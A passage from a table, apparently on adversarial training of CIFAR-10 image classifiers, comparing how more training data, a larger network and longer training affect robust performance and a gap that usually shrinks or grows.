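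| More training data | Rises on CIFAR-10, but can fall when ε exceeds the class signal | Usually shrinks |
| Larger network | Usually rises | May change little, but can grow if the smaller network could not fit the attacked training images |
| Longer adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Rises slightly | Grows |
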